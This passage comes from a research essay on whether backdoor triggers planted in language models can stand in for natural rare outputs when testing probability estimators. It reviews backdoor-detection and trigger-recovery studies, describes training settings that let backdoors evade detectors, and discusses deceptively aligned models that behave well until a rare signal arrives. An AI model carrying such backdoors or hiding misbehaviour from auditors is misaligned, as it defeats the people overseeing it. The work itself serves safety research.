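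Anthropic then investigated why such a crude method worked. Of 1,000 random directions, the best reached 95.3%. In the middle layers, activations on coding questions varied most along the direction that separated triggered from untriggered questions. This direction hardly separated questions on other subjects, which the model answers normally in either year, so it seems to represent the coming misbehaviour and not just the date. The researchers suggest that the way they inserted the backdoor may partly explain this strong signal. They say it is an open question whether a model that became deceptive naturally would have one.

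Even a signal this strong does not give a probability. Suppose the detector catches every triggered prompt and wrongly flags 1% of the others. At a trigger probability of 10^-9, it would flag ten million ordinary prompts for every triggered one. Estimating the output rate would also require knowing the far tail of the score distribution for ordinary prompts. The direction could still be useful, for instance as a candidate for the direction QLD needs.

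Fine-tuning can also leave a signal on inputs unrelated to the planted behaviour. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 models fine-tuned on narrow subjects, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 random texts and averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens. They translated this difference into words, which included "Culinary" for the baking model. They also added an amplified version of the difference back into the model to see what it would write.

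An AI agent with this information identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. An agent without it that could send 50 prompts to both versions did so for 39%. Minder and colleagues found little or no such trace after ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects. They think the trace is a form of overfitting, because all the examples in a narrow dataset have something in common. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training examples weakened the trace considerably, and when there were as many unrelated texts as training examples, the agents mostly failed. In one model, though, adding unrelated texts also weakened the false beliefs that the training was meant to instil.

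This matters for activation extrapolation because a fine-tuned network may contain, on every ordinary input, a hint that a naturally trained one lacks. An estimator tested on fine-tuned triggers could then score well by picking up signs of the fine-tuning, although most of these 33 models had no trigger, and reading the trace requires the original model, which an estimator doesn't normally get.

Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, compared planted and natural cases more directly. They trained Llama 3.1 8B models to give a fixed reply to prompts on certain themes, such as fruit, or astrology in prophetic language. Starting from the reply alone, they searched for internal features that would make the model produce it, then inferred the theme from those features. They identified all three planted triggers, including one that Hua planted and Qin found without being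 told what it was.

Qin and colleagues then ran the same search on an ordinary fact. The unmodified model can answer a request to name two moons with "Phobos and Deimos", the moons of Mars, so the search should have found features related to Mars. Their best method found none among its top results. A simpler method found one, in one of the three layers they tried, among a list of unrelated features. They warn that fixed replies may make planted triggers especially easy to recover, and that their methods may not be robust enough. The second explanation is hard to rule out because they never checked that the Mars features could produce the answer.

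Training on its own can also produce triggers with a strong signal. *GlitchProber* (2024) reports that glitch tokens cause abnormal activity in two main components of a language model, and uses a simple classifier to detect them from this activity. Planted triggers may resemble glitch tokens more than they resemble most natural rare outputs.

### Where the firing inputs lie

Every input that fires the c0ffee switch has the same ending, so an importance sampler needs to find only that ending. If ten unrelated endings each contributed a tenth of the output rate, a sampler that found one and concentrated on it would give an estimate ten times too low, even though its samples would be consistent with each other.

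Natural failures seem to come from many separate groups of inputs, each fairly broad. Murray and colleagues built a search program that combines features of prompts, such as "uses formal vocabulary", and keeps the combinations that lead to bad replies. Separate runs settled on different kinds of prompt, so the team usually did 15 in parallel. Each failure also covered many wordings. When they rewrote the top prompts from each search in 20 ways and sampled 100 replies to each version, the failure rate was generally still in the tens of percent. Wu and Hilton note that training a model on the bad inputs from one search method generally gives weak protection against other methods, which also suggests that the groups are separate.

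Fine-tuned triggers fall somewhere in between. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes a model whose planted trigger is a citation of a section of an internet standard. When the researchers tried 42 prefixes of ten kinds, the model responded more narrowly than they expected; they had thought any similar citation would work. But *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (2020) shows that people who don't know the trigger in an image classifier can construct several others that work. The contestants in the trojan competition did the same with language models. Unplanned triggers make it harder for a tester to get an exact answer, but they also make a fine-tuned network more like a natural one.

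### Too easy, too hard or the right model?

The objection that planted triggers are too easy applies mainly to fine-tuned ones. An estimator could do well on them by exploiting a prominent internal direction, a trace on unrelated text or a fixed reply, and a natural case might have none of these. The researchers who built these models share the concern, which gives it extra weight. Minder and colleagues call the traces artificially strong and recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the planted behaviour. This removes most of the trace they know about, but they can't be sure nothing else remains.

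The complaint that planted triggers are an unrealistically hard test is more convincing for hand-written and cryptographic triggers. A c0ffee switch is undetectable on ordinary inputs because someone designed it that way, whereas gradient descent changes a network in small steps that reduce errors on actual examples, without deliberately hiding the result. If most natural rare outputs are graded, an estimator could be accurate on nearly all of them and still score zero on the switch. The Alignment Research Center agrees that ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as its own cryptographic backdoor. But it thinks training could well produce something loosely similar, since most trained networks are already largely unreadable to the people who study them. The evidence for graded behaviour also has a selection effect. Researchers can only study the natural rare outputs they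 find, so sharp, well-hidden ones would be missing from every study described here.

The third view is that a planted trigger is the right model for one danger, a system that behaves well until it receives a rare signal. The Alignment Research Center draws this analogy between backdoored and deceptively aligned models, with the unmodified network corresponding to a model that is safe everywhere. In a 2024 talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the center's Jacob Hilton described introducing an adversary as a worst-case assumption about the training process.

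A deceptive model's trigger would have to be rare even without an adversary, because training would correct misbehaviour that occurred often enough. The Alignment Research Center assumes that the number of training examples grows in proportion to the number of parameters, and argues that misbehaviour can survive training only if its rate is small compared with roughly one over the number of parameters. For a network with a billion parameters, that means well below one in a billion on the training distribution. Measured reference probabilities go down to only about one in a billion.

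The analogy between planted triggers and deception is weakest in how the trigger is chosen. In the Alignment Research Center's formal game, the trigger is a random input. An attacker who could choose the trigger freely could take two functions that agree almost everywhere and pick an input where the functions differ, and the defender couldn't tell which function was the original. A deceptive model's trigger wouldn't be random, because it would come from the model's own reasoning about its situation. The winning defence in the game is to learn a fresh copy of the function from random examples, which works because those examples are unlikely to include a random trigger. The center doubts that this would help against real deception, since retraining could produce the same deceptive reasoning again. It also worries that methods which favour simpler or more general solutions might favour deception.

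An estimator tested on c0ffee faces a similar gap, because a random string has no connection to anything else the network has learned, whereas a model checking whether it had left training would use what it knows about dates, tests and users. For this reason, Qin and colleagues planted themes instead of arbitrary strings. Strings and themes can overlap, though. In a comment on their work, Jan Betley points out that a command to install a future version of some software is an exact string, but also shows that the date is later than a certain point. The Alignment Research Center suggests changing its game so that the attacker may choose any trigger that satisfies a formal condition that takes a lot of computation to check. A trigger that depends on the network's knowledge of the world would be even closer to the danger people have in mind, but a tester usually couldn't calculate its probability.

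## Has success on planted faults carried over to real ones?

No one has published tests of probability estimators on planted triggers, so there is no direct evidence that success there carries over to natural rare outputs. Researchers in other fields have asked the same question about their own planted faults. Software testing has the best data, because researchers can run the same tests on artificial and real faults. Work on backdoor detectors is closer in subject, but it mostly compares one kind of planting with another. For a few mathematical problems, researchers can prove that planting makes no difference.

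### Small changes to working code

A test suite is a set of checks that programmers run on a program. To measure how well a suite finds faults, researchers make many copies of the program, each with one small artificial fault, such as a deleted line or a plus sign changed to a minus. They call each copy a mutant, and the share of mutants that a suite catches is its mutation score. They use mutants because nobody has a complete list of a program's real faults.

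Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, tested planted faults, called mutants, as a substitute for real ones in Space, a program of about 5,900 lines from the European Space Agency with 38 known real faults. They drew 5,000 random suites of 100 tests each. On average, the suites caught 75% of the mutants and 77% of the real faults.

They also tested seven smaller programs with faults that experienced programmers had written by hand and meant to be realistic. The suites caught 6 to 34 percentage points fewer of these faults than of the mutants. The hand-written faults also seemed harder to catch than real ones. On average, 3.5% of test cases exposed a given hand-written fault, compared with 14% for a real fault in Space. This is probably partly because the people who assembled the hand-written faults had thrown out 38% of the candidates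 for being too easy. The mutants were thus closer to real faults than the hand-written faults were, although only one program had real faults to compare.

Similar averages don't show that the suites that do well on mutants also do well on real faults. Individual suites caught between 65% and 82% of the mutants in Space, but between 53% and 97% of its real faults. Later researchers studying the same program found only a weak correlation between how well a suite detected mutants and how well it detected real faults.

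Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) used much more data in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, with 357 real faults from five Java programs and 230,000 mutants. For each fault, they compared the programmers' test suite with and without a test that exposes the fault. For 73% of the faults, the added test also caught at least one more mutant. For another 10%, better rules for making mutants would have helped. The remaining 17% had no obvious equivalent among simple changes, mostly because the programmer had used a wrong algorithm and had to modify or rewrite it.

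They then generated about 35,000 more suites automatically. A suite that runs more of a program's code tends to catch more faults of every kind, so they compared suites only on code that both suites ran. For 182 of 194 real faults, the suites that caught the fault had significantly higher mutation scores than those that missed it. In *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, Fraser and Just (2021) later found a similar link between mutants and past high-priority faults in a dataset of almost 15 million mutants.

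However, the 2014 comparison didn't hold the number of tests constant. *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (Papadakis, Shin and colleagues, 2018) controlled for suite size, using 299 real faults in Java and C programs. When suites varied in size, the correlation between mutation score and catching a real fault was mostly between 0.35 and 0.75. Among suites of the same size, it fell to between about 0.05 and 0.20. Most of the apparent agreement came from larger suites catching more faults of both kinds, planted and real.

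Mutation scores were still useful at the top of the range. Papadakis and colleagues compared the top-scoring 10% of test suites with random suites of the same size. Where the difference was statistically significant, the top suites were more likely to catch the fault, by an average of 11 percentage points in the Java programs and 46 in the C programs. They found no significant improvement for 40% of the Java faults and 13% of the C faults.

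The proposed explanation is that very few mutants resemble any particular real fault. For half the faults, at least one mutant was caught by almost exactly the same tests as the fault, but such mutants made up less than 1% of the total. The overall score therefore depends mainly on mutants that have little to do with the fault.

The same could happen with estimators, with the computing budget in place of suite size. More computing should improve most estimators on both planted and natural outputs, so a comparison across budgets could show a strong correlation even if planted triggers were useless for choosing between two methods with the same budget.

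These software faults were also far from rare. If 14% of test cases expose a fault, ordinary sampling finds it within a few tries. The mutant studies are good evidence about whether planted faults can stand in for real ones, but they provide little evidence about events with a probability of 10^-9.

### Bugs behind a magic number

Fuzzing comes closer to the problem of rare outputs. A fuzzer is a program that feeds another program huge numbers of generated inputs to find one that crashes it. To compare fuzzers, researchers built LAVA, a tool that automatically inserts bugs into real programs. Its best-known collection, LAVA-M, has nearly 2,400 bugs in four standard utilities. *Adaptive Grey-Box Fuzz-Testing with Thompson Sampling* (2018) describes each bug as firing only when four bytes at a certain place in the input match a fixed random value. The trigger is all-or-nothing, much like c0ffee,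 and uniformly random input bytes would set it off with probability 2^-32, or about 2 × 10^-10.

Such a trigger has a weakness, which is that the program must contain the value to check for it. Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, ran the fuzzer AFL on programs with 861 inserted bugs, mostly from newer versions of LAVA. AFL found 15 on its own and 655 when given a list of the constants that appear in each program. The list contained almost no useful information except how LAVA had planted the bugs. An estimator could similarly read c0ffee from the weights of a hand-written neuron and get a perfect score, without being any better at estimating the probabilities of natural outputs.

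*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) had already warned that LAVA-M's bugs may not resemble those found in the wild. It also noted that LAVA's developers had shown that fairly simple techniques could find all of its bugs. By then, LAVA-M had been used to evaluate five fuzzers within two years.

Bundt and colleagues also looked for real bugs. They ran eight fuzzers on 20 programs, using more than 80 years of processor time. Three of the original programs had 50 publicly reported bugs in the versions the team used, and the fuzzers found none of them.

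The experiment's setup partly explains this poor result. The researchers had triggering inputs for 35 of the 50 bugs. Of those, 17 were in a network tool and needed command-line options that the experiment never used, so no fuzzer could have found them. Most of the known bugs were also visible only with a memory checker, which the experiment didn't use. In a separate experiment, improved versions of two of the fuzzers occasionally found three of the four known bugs in another program.

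The locations of the bugs are better evidence. Bundt and colleagues measured how many steps each bug was from the code that fuzzers typically reach within an hour. In the three programs with known real bugs, 172 of the 204 inserted bugs were at most one step away, but the two real bugs they examined by hand were at least two whole functions away. In the database program SQLite, the inputs that trigger the known real bugs ran 10,454 blocks of code, 34% of which the fuzzers never reached.

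LAVA puts its bugs near well-travelled code because it inserts them along the path that a known input takes through the program. This lets it guarantee that some input triggers each bug. A tester who plants c0ffee among independent characters also gives up realism to get a known answer.

Making the planted bugs more complicated helped only a little. Some newer LAVA bugs depend on three input values, for example through the condition x·y − z = C, where C is a constant. Several fuzzers got around this by setting x and y to zero, which leaves a check on a single value. The median time to find a bug rose from about one minute to four in the easier programs, and was only around three hours in the harder ones.

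The experiment doesn't show whether the ranking of fuzzers on planted bugs would hold for real bugs, because every fuzzer scored zero on the real ones. QSYM did best on planted bugs, finding the most in 10 of 16 programs. It works out what input would satisfy a condition instead of guessing, which might well help with real bugs too, but a fuzzer that is better at reaching distant code could overtake it.

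*Magma* (2020) takes 118 real bugs that programmers had already fixed and puts them back into newer versions of seven programs, so testers know where the bugs are without relying on artificial ones. In their retrospective, *The Impact of Magma* (2026), Hazimeh and Herrera emphasise the difference between reaching the faulty code and triggering the bug in it, which the benchmark records separately. However, Bundt and colleagues point out that a collection of known bugs may favour small improvements on the techniques that discovered them.

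A planting tool can also share assumptions with the tools under test. *Automated Customized Bug-Benchmark Generation* (2019) raises this concern about EvilCoder, which inserts bugs using static analysis (examining code without running it). The bugs inherit the limitations of that analysis, so they may bias a comparison of other static analysis tools. Testing QLD on the two-halves network carries the same risk.

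### The same trigger, trained harder or softer

Tests of backdoor detectors don't usually include natural faults, but they can show whether a detector still works when the trigger is planted differently. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, studied three detectors that had done well in competitions. Two, PICCOLO and DBS, use gradients to search for a string that changes the model's answers. The third, a meta classifier, compares summary statistics of the model's weights with those of models known to be clean or backdoored. On a standard benchmark of 140 models, the detectors caught 69% to 81% of the backdoored models and cleared 83% to 100% of the clean ones.

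They then planted triggers in a small language model that they had trained to classify film reviews or hate speech. The trigger was a rare word, a sentence or an unusual sentence structure. They trained each one in with three different intensities:

- Moderate training used typical settings, with the trigger in 3% of the training examples, and stopped when the firing rate reached 70%.
- Conservative training put the trigger in only 0.5% of the examples, learned more slowly, and stopped at the same firing rate.
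- Aggressive training used the same examples as moderate training but learned five times as fast, for 200 passes through the data.

Conservative and aggressive training each made the backdoors harder to detect than moderate training did in 12 of the 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector. In the worst case, the meta classifier went from catching all the backdoored models to catching none. Conservative training reduced PICCOLO's performance more, while aggressive training had the larger effect on DBS and the meta classifier. A ranking of the detectors could therefore depend on how long the planter trained the model.

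Yan and colleagues examined one sentence trigger to find out why. With aggressive training, the search had almost no gradient to follow except very close to the exact trigger. With conservative training, the gradient still led the search to the trigger, but the trigger's effect was weaker, so the detector was unlikely to identify it.

This difference resembles the one between the counting network and the switch network, except that here it comes from training settings alone. It suggests that a tester who fine-tunes a trigger can partly control how graded it is. The usual checks wouldn't reveal the difference, because all three kinds of model had 91% to 95% accuracy on clean inputs and nearly all the models had firing rates above 74%.

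### Finding the planted string

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested methods of recovering the trigger itself. They built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The triggers included the token "pls", a phrase giving the year as 2027, and names for Joe Biden. The planted behaviours included answering harmful requests and describing a particular person negatively.

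The simplest method tried candidate triggers one at a time on about 150 prompts and ranked them by how often they produced the planted behaviour. It ranked the real trigger first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Gradient-based search methods never recovered the real trigger and instead found generic jailbreaks, as contestants in the trojan competition had.

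However, the ranking method was given a list that already contained the planted trigger along with about 24,000 random tokens, and the researchers inserted each candidate at the position used in training. A list of every possible five-token trigger from a 50,000-token vocabulary would have about 3 × 10^23 entries. The test shows that the method can pick out a supplied trigger, which is much easier than finding one.

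Even then, many strings other than the trigger had the same effect. In one model that classified prompts as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random candidates already produced the planted answer, so ranking the trigger first was uninformative. In a model whose trigger was made of names for Joe Biden, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set off the planted behavior up to 97% of the time.

A method that used the model's weights did better than the gradient searches. It measured how much each candidate weakened the link between the model's refusals and the weights responsible for them. Hughes and colleagues report in a post about the benchmark that this method, combined with a measure of refusal, recovered 42% of the triggers. A method's success thus depended partly on whether it measured something that this kind of planting changes. There is no evidence yet on whether natural triggers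 change it too.

The researchers themselves doubt that backdoors made with lightweight fine-tuning are realistic. Their models often became generally easier to jailbreak, so a company would probably notice and not deploy them. Hughes and colleagues tried to remove such side effects by training some models to stay close to the original on clean prompts. But this also weakened triggers that suppress refusals, lowering their average firing rate from about 39% to about 9%.

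Failure on a planted trigger can be as poor a guide as success to how an estimator will perform on natural outputs. Gradient-based importance sampling fails on a c0ffee switch, yet it beat a constant guess throughout Wu and Hilton's benchmark of natural rare tokens. Hughes and colleagues still consider the simple backdoors a useful baseline, because a defence that fails on them will probably fail on more sophisticated ones. That may be true of defences against attackers who get better at hiding, but it doesn't apply to estimators and natural outputs.

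One precaution is to finish the method before anyone builds the test cases. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, fixed a rule for reading a trigger from a model's weights before running it on new trigger designs. This prevents a researcher from tuning the rule to the test, but it doesn't make the rule general. The rule failed when the planting was adapted to defeat it.

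### Problems with a planted solution

Mathematicians and physicists also plant answers, and they can calculate the effect of planting exactly. In a satisfiability problem, such as the random logical formulas described earlier, the task is to find bits that meet a list of conditions. When a solver finds no solution, it may be unclear whether one exists, so a tester may choose a secret answer first and keep only the conditions it meets.

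The conditions may then reveal the secret answer. Suppose each condition specifies a value for each of three bits and requires at least one of them to be right. A random condition matches the secret answer on any given bit half the time, but the tester has thrown out the conditions that match on none of the three. That leaves seven of the eight possible patterns of matches, and a given bit matches in four of them. If a bit appears in 100 conditions, the value specified most often is the secret one about 92% of the time.

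The tester can hide the answer better with a different rule for the conditions. The table shows what remains visible under each rule.

| Number of the three bits that match the secret answer | Chance that a given bit matches | Chance that two given bits both match or both don't |
|---|---|---|
| Any number (no planting) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| At least one | 4/7 | 3/7 |
| One or two | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| One or three | 1/2 | 1/2 |

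The last rule is a parity condition, like the groups of three bits described earlier that defeat estimators using only means and covariances. It can't be detected from single bits or pairs of bits. The answer isn't necessarily hard to find, however, because ordinary linear algebra solves parity conditions quickly.

A simple formula describes what planting does in general. Suppose every possible answer solves the same number of problems, and the tester first picks an answer at random and then picks a problem that it solves. A problem with 1,000 solutions can come from 1,000 different secret answers, so it turns up 1,000 times as often as a problem with one solution. For any problem,

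(probability with planting) / (probability without planting) = (its number of solutions) / (average number of solutions).

If a network outputs "tea" whenever its input solves the problem, the number of solutions determines the output rate. Planting therefore favours networks with high output rates and never produces one with a rate of zero. An estimator that tends to overestimate will look better on planted networks than it would on random ones.

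The formula also shows that planting makes almost no difference when every problem has nearly the average number of solutions, because the ratio is then always close to 1. Researchers call such planting "quiet". For example, if the number of solutions is always within 1% of the average, no method's success rate can differ by more than half a percentage point between planted and random problems, even with unlimited computing power.

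Planting can be perfectly quiet when the trigger is a set of parity conditions. Suppose the input has 128 bits and the network outputs "tea" only when the input meets 30 parity conditions, none of which follows from the others. Exactly 2^98 inputs meet all 30, whichever parities the tester chooses, so the output rate is 2^-30, or about one in a billion. Setting the parities to fit a secret input gives the same distribution of networks as setting them by coin flips, so any estimator would do equally well, on average, on planted and random networks. If some conditions did follow from others, random parities could contradict each other but planted ones could not, and this difference would reveal the planting.

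Spin glasses give a similar example from physics. A spin glass is a model of a magnetic material in which each atom points up or down, and each connected pair has a rule that its atoms should either match or differ. The task is to find the arrangement that breaks the fewest rules. When the rules are random, usually no arrangement satisfies them all. If a tester picks a secret arrangement and sets every rule to agree with it, the problem becomes trivial, because the solver can choose a direction for one atom and follow the rules from neighbour to neighbour.

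The tester can make the problem more realistic by reversing some preferences at random, but closed loops of connected atoms can still show signs of the planting. Without reversals, every loop has an even number of "differ" preferences, compared with half the loops in a random spin glass. If the tester reverses 10% of the preferences, the share of loops with an even number is about 76% for loops of three atoms and 55% for loops of ten. More reversals hide the secret arrangement better, but some other arrangement may then violate fewer preferences, so the tester no longer knows the right answer for certain, as is also the case with fine-tuned triggers.

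### When planted faults were good substitutes

The proof for quiet planting holds only if the planted and natural cases have nearly the same distribution. Nobody knows the natural distribution for rare outputs in trained networks, so the ratio in the formula can't be calculated. The software studies suggest what may help when there is no proof.

Mutants have a better record than LAVA bugs, although researchers judged the two in different ways. One likely reason is that fixed rules spread mutants throughout existing code, including hard-to-test places, while LAVA adds new code, nearly always of the same form, in places that a known input already reaches. Mutants failed mainly on faults that no small change resembles, such as a wrong algorithm. Planted triggers might similarly fail to represent rare outputs that depend on a network's understanding of its situation.

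Success on planted faults also carried over better in some comparisons than in others. Among test suites of equal size, choosing those with the highest mutation scores often helped to catch real faults, but the scores were a poor guide to ranking the other suites. Choosing the better of two good estimators is more like ranking those other suites, so it needs a closer match between planted and natural outputs than the software studies found between planted and real faults.

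In all of this work, a method succeeds by finding a fault or detecting its presence, regardless of whether the fault would occur once in a thousand inputs or once in a trillion. An importance sampler also has to find triggering inputs, but finding some of them doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate. The evidence from these fields is therefore weak for importance samplers, and weaker for activation extrapolation, which never looks for triggering inputs.

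## What experiment would show whether rankings on planted triggers hold for natural rare outputs?

The most direct experiment would run every estimator on both natural and planted rare outputs in the same network, with the same input distribution and matching output rates. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment, but researchers in neighbouring fields have already built most of its parts.

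### Designs that pair artificial and natural cases

The closest published design comes from research on circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular computation. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) compared three kinds of transformer on the same small tasks: one compiled from a program by Tracr, one trained to imitate the program's internal steps, and one trained on the task in the ordinary way. The researchers ran an automatic circuit finder on each, disabled the parts it rejected at various strictness settings, and measured the remaining accuracy. On 11 randomly chosen tasks, the imitation-trained networks' results were closer to those of the ordinarily trained networks than the compiled networks' results were.

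However, Gupta and colleagues could score five circuit finders only on artificial networks, because nobody knows the true circuits in the natural ones. Rare outputs don't have this problem, because a tester can count how often a natural output occurs.

Reese and colleagues asked whether detectors that find planted backdoors well also find natural weaknesses well. They searched image classifiers for natural patches of the same size and position as the planted triggers. None of these patches worked more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers almost always worked. A detector might therefore miss the natural patches because they were weaker, not because they were natural. Matching the output rates removes one such difference between planted and natural cases.

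### The paired test

The tester starts with small transformers trained on ordinary text, like those in Wu and Hilton's benchmark. Most of the prompt stays fixed, and each of eight positions holds one of 16 equally likely tokens. The tester can then run all 2^32 inputs and get every output's exact rate. Ordinary words are a better choice for the 16 tokens than hexadecimal characters, because on hexadecimal strings Wu and Hilton found 159 suitable targets in the two-layer model and 135 in the four-layer model, short of the 256 they wanted.

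The natural targets are tokens that the network already outputs at rates between 10^-9 and 10^-5, or on 5 to about 43,000 of the inputs. For each one, the tester plants another output with nearly the same rate. For example, if a natural token appears on 37 inputs, the tester can plant a trigger that matches 36 inputs by accepting six tokens at each of two positions and one token at each of the other six positions.

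Every method then estimates both rates with the same settings, the same 65,536 network runs and the same limit on other arithmetic. The tester records the error as log10(estimate / true rate), which is 0 when the estimate is exact, 1 when it is ten times too high and −1 when it is ten times too low.

The tester can use fine-tuned triggers too, because the full count includes any stray outputs.

### What would count as transfer

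Results on planted triggers could carry over to natural rare outputs in three senses. The methods could rank in the same order, each method's errors could have the same direction and size, or each method could fail in the same ways.

Planted and natural outputs can give the same ranking of methods even when the sizes of the errors differ. Suppose method A's estimates are 3 times too high on natural outputs and method B's are 10 times too high, while on planted ones they are 300 and 1,000 times too high. Using the planted results to correct A would make its natural estimates 100 times too low. Average errors can also match when individual errors differ. A method that is 100 times too high on half its targets and 100 times too low on the rest has the same average log error as a perfect one. The tester should therefore also record the share of estimates that are more than ten times too high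 or too low, and how the error changes with rarity. Estimates of zero need a separate count because they have no logarithm.

Rankings on natural outputs vary between input distributions, so we can't expect rankings on planted triggers to match them all perfectly. In Wu and Hilton's results for the four-layer model, their four methods come in six different orders across the eight input distributions, although some of the gaps are tiny. Planted triggers are useful if they predict the natural results on one distribution at least as well as the natural results on another distribution do.

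### Controls

The way a tester plants a behaviour can change which methods work for finding it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery and secret political loyalties, in four ways each. An AI agent then tried to identify the behaviour with various tools. With the best tool, it succeeded in 87% of runs on one group of models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. The tool's advantage largely disappeared on models that had learned from example conversations and were then trained not to confess, using the stronger of two methods.

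The paired test should therefore wire its triggers in several ways. A single formula covers the range from graded to all-or-nothing. If the trigger has k conditions and an input meets m of them, the planted neuron can add

K · max(0, m − c) / (k − c)

to the output's score. With c = 0, every condition raises the score. With c = k − 0.5, nothing happens until the input meets all of them. A graded trigger may fire on some near-misses, so the tester adjusts K until the counted rate matches the natural token's. The test should also include triggers made of two halves and fine-tuned ones.

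Another control is to check that planting didn't disturb the natural outputs. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) offer an example in *Hubble*, a study of memorisation. They trained pairs of language models in the same way, except that one model in each pair also saw inserted passages. They randomly chose how often to insert each passage, from 0 to 256 times, and removed 7,540 training documents that already matched the insertions. They also checked that the insertions hadn't reduced the models' general abilities, and trained extra models with only some types of passage inserted to see whether the types interfered with each other.

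The tester can keep the original network and count how often each natural token appears before and after planting. If 256 all-or-nothing triggers have rates spread evenly on a log scale, they override the output on only about 0.03% of inputs. Most natural rates should barely change, but a token that appears on five inputs could lose one by chance, and the tester should drop such cases. The tester should also run the estimators on some natural tokens in both networks. If an estimate changes when the true rate hasn't, the planting has affected the estimator. This could happen with QLD and GA-AMLS because the planted neurons may alter the activations these methods use.

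Some networks should have no trigger, because detectors can mistake clean models for ones with triggers. In most of the rounds that Reese and colleagues analysed, between 4% and 14% of the clean models were misclassified by at least half of the detector teams. The tester can also reserve twice as many new outputs as needed and choose at random which half get triggers, so that the other half can never occur. If a method gives similar estimates for both halves, it has not detected the triggers, even if some of its estimates happen to be close to the true probabilities.

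Different people should plant the triggers and build the estimators. The TrojAI programme had separate teams for the two jobs and kept its test models hidden from the detector builders. The estimator builders should freeze their code before anyone designs a trigger. Until then, they can tune it on natural tokens with rates between 10^-5 and 10^-3, as Wu and Hilton did, because those are common enough to measure by sampling. The tester should also choose the summary statistics in advance, because the choice can change the ranking. When Bundt and colleagues compared how much of the SQLite database program each fuzzer reached, Honggfuzz came first by the median and AFL by the mean.

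### How many tokens?

Suppose the log10 errors have a standard deviation of 1 for both kinds of output. With 256 targets of each kind, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

√(1/256 + 1/256) = 0.088.

A true difference of 0.2 (a factor of about 1.6) is then about 2.3 standard errors, so the test would be significant at the 5% level about 62% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 390 targets of each kind.

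The assumed standard deviation is reasonable but may be too low. Parulekar and Liu found a spread on the log scale of 0.6 to 1.8 for QLD and 0.7 to 3.1 for GA-AMLS. With a standard deviation of 3.1, a difference of 0.2 would be only 0.7 standard errors. Repeating these two methods on the same target would barely reduce the standard error, since their estimates hardly change from run to run. The importance samplers may vary more between runs, so they would need a few repeats.

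### Why more networks matter more

This calculation applies to a single network. All its tokens share the same weights, so a quirk of that network can shift the whole comparison, and adding tokens won't average the quirk away. Suppose the true difference between planted and natural errors varies across networks with a standard deviation of 0.3. Nobody has measured this number, so 0.3 is only a guess. With N networks and n targets of each kind per network, the standard error is

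√(0.3²/N + 2/(N·n)).

| Networks | Targets of each kind per network | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 2,560 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 26 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 64 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 256 | 0.07 |

Spreading about 256 tokens over ten networks cuts the error by more than half, while using ten times as many tokens in one network barely reduces it. The networks could share an architecture and training text but start from different random weights.

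A test on twenty networks with 64 targets of each kind looks feasible. With four ways of planting, each network has five versions including the original, so the tester needs 100 full counts of 2^32 inputs. That is about four times as many runs as Wu and Hilton used for their references. GA-AMLS, the slowest method, would need about a month on one processor at its published speed, not counting the control runs.

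### Why the order of a few methods is weak evidence

Five published methods would suit this test: the Gaussian baseline, QLD, ITGIS, MHIS and GA-AMLS. The rank correlation between the methods' order on planted outputs and their order on natural ones is a natural summary, but with so few methods a high correlation can easily be luck. Two random orders have a rank correlation of 0.8 or more one time in six with four methods, and 0.9 or more one time in 24 with five.

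Those odds also treat the methods as unrelated, although two are importance samplers and three use activation extrapolation. If the methods differ mainly by family, much of the agreement between rankings could arise because the same family does better in both, which would happen by chance half the time.

Comparing the methods in pairs is more informative, because it shows whether the gap between two methods has the same sign and a similar size on both kinds of output. Testing more networks makes each comparison more precise, but it can't show that the result would hold for a sixth method that works differently.

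### What is lost by staying small

Exact counting limits the test to small input spaces and, in practice, small networks. Rankings on planted triggers might hold for natural outputs in a four-layer model but not in a large one, where combinations of tokens may matter more. Eight varying positions also leave little room for the many separate groups of inputs that seem to cause natural failures. A fixed prompt with random words in it can't test whether a model detects that it has left training. The test also can't measure rates like 10^-12, which are too low to occur with 2^32 equally likely inputs.

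A partial remedy is to repeat the comparison in a larger model, using outputs common enough to sample, such as those with rates around 10^-6. If the planted and natural results differed more in larger models, that would be a reason not to rely on the small test.

### Which results would settle it?

The tester should decide in advance how large a difference is acceptable. A factor of two, or 0.3 on the log10 scale, seems reasonable for estimators that are often wrong by much more. Planted benchmarks would gain strong support if, for every method, the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference between planted and natural errors fell within ±0.3. A non-significant difference isn't enough, because a small experiment would usually produce one. With 20 networks and 64 targets of each kind, the interval would extend about 0.16 either side of the measured difference, which is narrow enough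 if the true difference is small. The methods should also fail in similar ways on both kinds of target, and any two methods with clearly different errors on natural outputs should rank in the same order on planted ones.

Clear reversals in the rankings would count against planted benchmarks, particularly if they recurred across networks and under every kind of wiring. A method that did well on fine-tuned triggers but no better than a constant guess on natural outputs would also be evidence against them, since it might be detecting traces of the fine-tuning. If no method did better than a constant guess on natural outputs, there would be no natural ranking to compare with, and the experiment would be as inconclusive as the fuzzer comparison by Bundt and colleagues.

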